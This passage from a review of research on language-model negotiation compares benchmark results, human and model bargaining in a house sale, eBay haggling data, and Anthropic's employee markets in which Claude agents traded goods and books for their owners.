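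The effects also change with the type of game. In a second family of games, the players divide a sum of money that loses value with each round. Telling each player how fast the money loses value for the other lowered efficiency by 1 to 3 points, and allowing messages raised it by up to 2. In a third family, a seller who knows the quality of a product tries to persuade a buyer to pay a fixed price. Allowing free text instead of a simple yes-or-no signal reduced the share of good products sold by 9 to 19 points. The finding that words add little therefore holds fairly consistently for haggling over a price, but not for every kind of deal.

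The models were hard to tell apart in the sales, perhaps partly because so many of the combinations leave nothing to gain. As sellers, 12 of the 13 were within 2 points of one another in average gain, with margins of error of about 0.6. A model's lead in a test with wide bargaining zones could almost disappear in a test that includes so many combinations with nothing to gain.

### The same house, sold by people and by models

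*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in the sale of a house. The asking price is $240,000, the seller's reservation price is $225,000 and the buyer's is $235,000, so a price of $230,000 splits the surplus equally. The human sessions come from an earlier dataset of people bargaining with each other. Each model bargained with a copy of itself in 100 sessions. In one version the two sides wrote freely, and in the other they exchanged only numbers.

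To describe how each side conceded, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to its offers:

y = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn and y is the offer. The tanh function goes from −1 to 1, so a buyer's offers rise from d − b to d + b. The value of a sets the pace, and the offers change fastest at turn c/a. Shah and colleagues derive two measures from the curve:

- **Burstiness** is |a| × b, after rescaling both numbers to run from 0 to 1 across all the sessions. It is high when a party makes large, sudden concessions.
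- **The concession-rigidity index (CRI)** is 1 − 1.32/(|a| × T), where T is the number of turns and 1.32/|a| is the approximate length of the steep part of the curve. It is near 1 when the concessions come in one short burst and near 0 when they are spread evenly.

Suppose two buyers bargain over the desk for five turns, and both have d = 75 and b = 15. The first has a = 1 and bids $61, $64, $75, $86 and $89, for a CRI of 0.74. The second has a = 0.3 and bids $67, $71, $75, $79 and $83, for a CRI of 0.12. The index measures when a party concedes, not how much, so the first buyer counts as more rigid even though it raised its bid by $28 and the second by only $16.

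| Who bargained | Median price, with words | Median price, numbers only | Buyer's CRI, with words | Seller's CRI, with words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

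People split the surplus equally, while the models' deals favoured the buyer. In the Yale tournament, sellers took most of the surplus, so the seller's advantage does not hold in every test. Removing the words changed median prices by at most $500.

Most of the difference in timing between models and humans is on the buyer's side. Model sellers had a burstiness of 0.47 to 0.51 with words, close to the human sellers' 0.51, but model buyers had 0.18 to 0.29, compared with 0.39 for human buyers. These figures are rough, since a curve with four adjustable numbers can fit almost any sequence of five or six offers.

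### Did the models misjudge the house or follow their prompts?

Shah and colleagues found that the buyers in all four models centred their offers on $225,000, which was the seller's secret limit. They interpret this as a failure to work out how much room there was to bargain. However, the buyers had no way of knowing that limit at the start, and the published buyer prompts, which come from a later part of the study, give the buyer a "target price" of $225,000. If the main prompts did too, the buyers were aiming for the number they had been given.

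People could also have reached an equal split by working out the market price, without any insight into each other's limits. Both sides saw the sizes and prices of three similar houses, which had all sold for between $124 and $125 per square foot. At that rate, this 1,846-square-foot house is worth about $230,000, which is near the midpoint between the two limits.

Six versions in the later part of the study give one or both sides good or bad alternatives and more or less time pressure. The prices did not follow bargaining power. With market information in the prompt, o4-mini's price was $226,300 when the seller was strong and $235,000 when the seller was weak. GPT-4o-mini's price was $225,000 in all six versions. Market information had more effect on GPT-4.1-mini, whose price was $225,000 in every version without it and between $230,000 and $233,800 with it.

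The study tested four small models from one company, which is too narrow a sample to support its abstract's conclusion that better models do not negotiate better. The conclusion also does not hold in TERMS-Bench, where the best model's share of the surplus was more than three times the worst one's. The weak response to bargaining power is more worrying, because a good result in a balanced sale may not predict how a model will do for someone who has to sell quickly. Nobody has repeated these six versions with the leading models of 2026.

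### People who bargained with a model

Shapira and colleagues also recruited 3,405 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, to play against Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the sales, people gained less than all 13 models, both as sellers and as buyers. Human sellers were 26.6 points behind Gemini 1.5 Flash and human buyers were 14.5 points behind, while every other model was slightly ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

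Xia and colleagues expected the opposite when they chose ChatGPT as a common counterpart, after a pilot in which one student outscored it. But the result doesn't establish that people are poor hagglers. The instruction screen for one sale listed an average bonus of 15 cents, so a participant had little reason to spend several minutes bargaining for a better price. The average gain also combines missed deals, poor prices and deals made at a loss, which have different causes.

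When dividing money, people who made the first proposal did better than every model, finishing 6.6 points above Gemini 1.5 Flash, while the best models finished 1.4 points above it. People who responded to a proposal did far worse, finishing 17.1 points below Gemini 1.5 Flash. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to judge later numbers against the first one mentioned. The correlation between the first proposal and the final payoff was 0.63 when a model opened against a person and 0.18 when a person opened against a model.

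A high correlation could also mean that people accepted the first proposal more often, since the opener's payoff then equals the one in that proposal. Either way, a seller model's success against another model may understate what it could get from a person by opening with a high price. All the participants faced Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, so the size of that effect for current models is unknown.

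### How people haggle on eBay

Paid participants in an experiment may not behave as they would with their own money. The largest record of real haggling comes from eBay, where sellers can invite offers below the listed price. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) covers 88 million of these listings, more than 25 million of which received an offer.

On eBay, the seller can accept, decline or counter the buyer's first offer. In the period the data cover, each side could make up to three offers (eBay raised the limit to five in 2017), and each offer expired after 48 hours. Bergemann and colleagues say their Yale simulator uses this protocol, but the Yale test allows ten rounds. An eBay buyer can also pay the listed price at any time.

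Most eBay negotiations are short. About a third end in immediate agreement, according to the published version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*. Only 1.1% reached the limit of three offers per side, and most of those ended without a deal. In the Yale tournament, the average session lasted six or seven rounds. Haggling over a few dollars isn't worth people's time, and the eBay data fit this explanation, since bargaining over cheap items differs from bargaining over expensive ones. Most price tests don't penalize the models for taking another round.

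The deal rates are harder to compare. On eBay, the buyer's and seller's true limits are unknown, so when a negotiation fails, they could have missed a feasible deal or been right to walk away. Models close over 90% of feasible deals in many tests, and eBay negotiations often fail, but that isn't enough to conclude that models bargain better than people.

Patience seems to help in both settings. Buyers who chose slower shipping, which Backus and colleagues use as a sign of patience, got lower prices. Experience also helped both buyers and sellers. A language model in a typical test starts every session with no memory of earlier ones, so it can't gain this kind of experience unless researchers train it on the test.

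People also like to split the difference. If a seller has asked $95 for the desk and the buyer bids $65, the seller's next price is often $80. Buyers and sellers on eBay accepted offers like this more often than some offers that were financially better for them. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, found the same preference in seven settings, including used-car sales, rickshaw rides and international tariff talks.

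The programmed counterpart in TERMS-Bench is no more likely to accept an offer because it is at the midpoint, although a person might be.

Messages may also matter more between people than between models. In May 2016, eBay's German site began letting desktop users attach a message to an offer, while mobile users still could not. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) compared the two groups and estimated that messages reduced failed negotiations by 14% among people who used the option. The benefit did not appear immediately, and the pattern suggests that repeat users learned what to write. The models in GLEE, which had no such practice, got no benefit from messages in sales.

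### Sixty-nine people and their Claude agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which Claude agents traded for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted items and haggled in Slack, the company's chat system, with no fixed negotiation protocol and no further help from the employees.

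The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people really exchanged the goods. Agents can therefore complete sales without the fixed action sets used in tests. The company ran three other versions of the market whose deals did not count. In two of the four versions, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

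The price tests' finding that stronger models bargain better also held with real goods. For the same item, Opus, the stronger model, got $2.68 more on average than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so each advantage was roughly 12% to 13%. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

Participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku, giving almost identical fairness ratings to deals made by the two models. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. User satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for measuring surplus.

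Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in the interview. For buyers, aggressive instructions raised the price by an estimated $0.56, but the p-value of 0.778 implies a 95% range from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. Aggressive instructions could therefore still save a buyer as much as a better model does. The evidence about the models is stronger because the company assigned them at random, while people chose their own instructions.

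Instructions had clear effects in other tests, for example when Bianchi and colleagues prompted models to act desperate and when Sehgal and colleagues reminded them to hurry. The small effect in the employee market may be specific to friendly trading between colleagues. One employee told Claude that it was important to seem nice and "not a haggler."

### When the agent has to learn what its owner wants

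A price test gives the buyer model an exact budget, such as $100 for the desk, and scores the deal against that number. An agent buying for a real person may have to estimate what the desk is worth to them. If the agent estimates $120 from a conversation, it might pay $110 and count this as a $10 gain. If the desk is worth only $100 to the person, they have lost $10. A test that supplies the budget can't reveal this kind of mistake.

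Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) measured how well agents understood their owners. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about their reading. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor. The goal was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, which provided a standard for checking the agents' guesses.

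The researchers compared each agent's ranking of ten books with its owner's, one pair at a time. The agents put the same book first as their owners did in 61% of the 45 pairs, while guessing would get half right. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. But if an agent were offered two of these books at random and always took the one it ranked higher, it would pick the book its owner liked less 39% of the time, however well it bargained.

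The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their owners. A longer interview with the owner might help such an agent more than a better haggling strategy. A high surplus share in a test that supplies the price limits does not predict how well a model would conduct that interview.

The researchers also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the results more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the first market's, because the researchers varied the instructions themselves. But both projects used only Claude models and only Anthropic employees, who had little reason to cheat one another.

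### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these studies tests the same current models under all three kinds of change. GLEE tests its models under many sets of rules, but the models are old. TERMS-Bench tests newer models, and their ranking stays much the same with Amazon prices, but the counterpart follows the same formulas in both versions. Running one group of models under the rules of AmazonHistoryPrice, the Yale test and TERMS-Bench, with the same costs and budgets, would show whether the ranking changes with the rules.

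The evidence about people has a similar gap, since it doesn't show how a leading model of 2026 would do against an experienced seller with real money at stake. In the house sale, people bargained with people and models bargained with copies of themselves, while in the Mechanical Turk games people faced one old model. The eBay data are public, so researchers could also check whether models offer to split the difference as often as people do, and whether they prefer those offers to slightly better ones.

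A useful experiment on agents that bargain for someone else would first ask people privately for the most they would pay for an item. An agent would then estimate that figure from a chat with each person and haggle over the item. The same agent could repeat the session with the true figure. The difference between the two results would show how much the person lost because the agent misunderstood them, and any remaining loss would be due to the bargaining.
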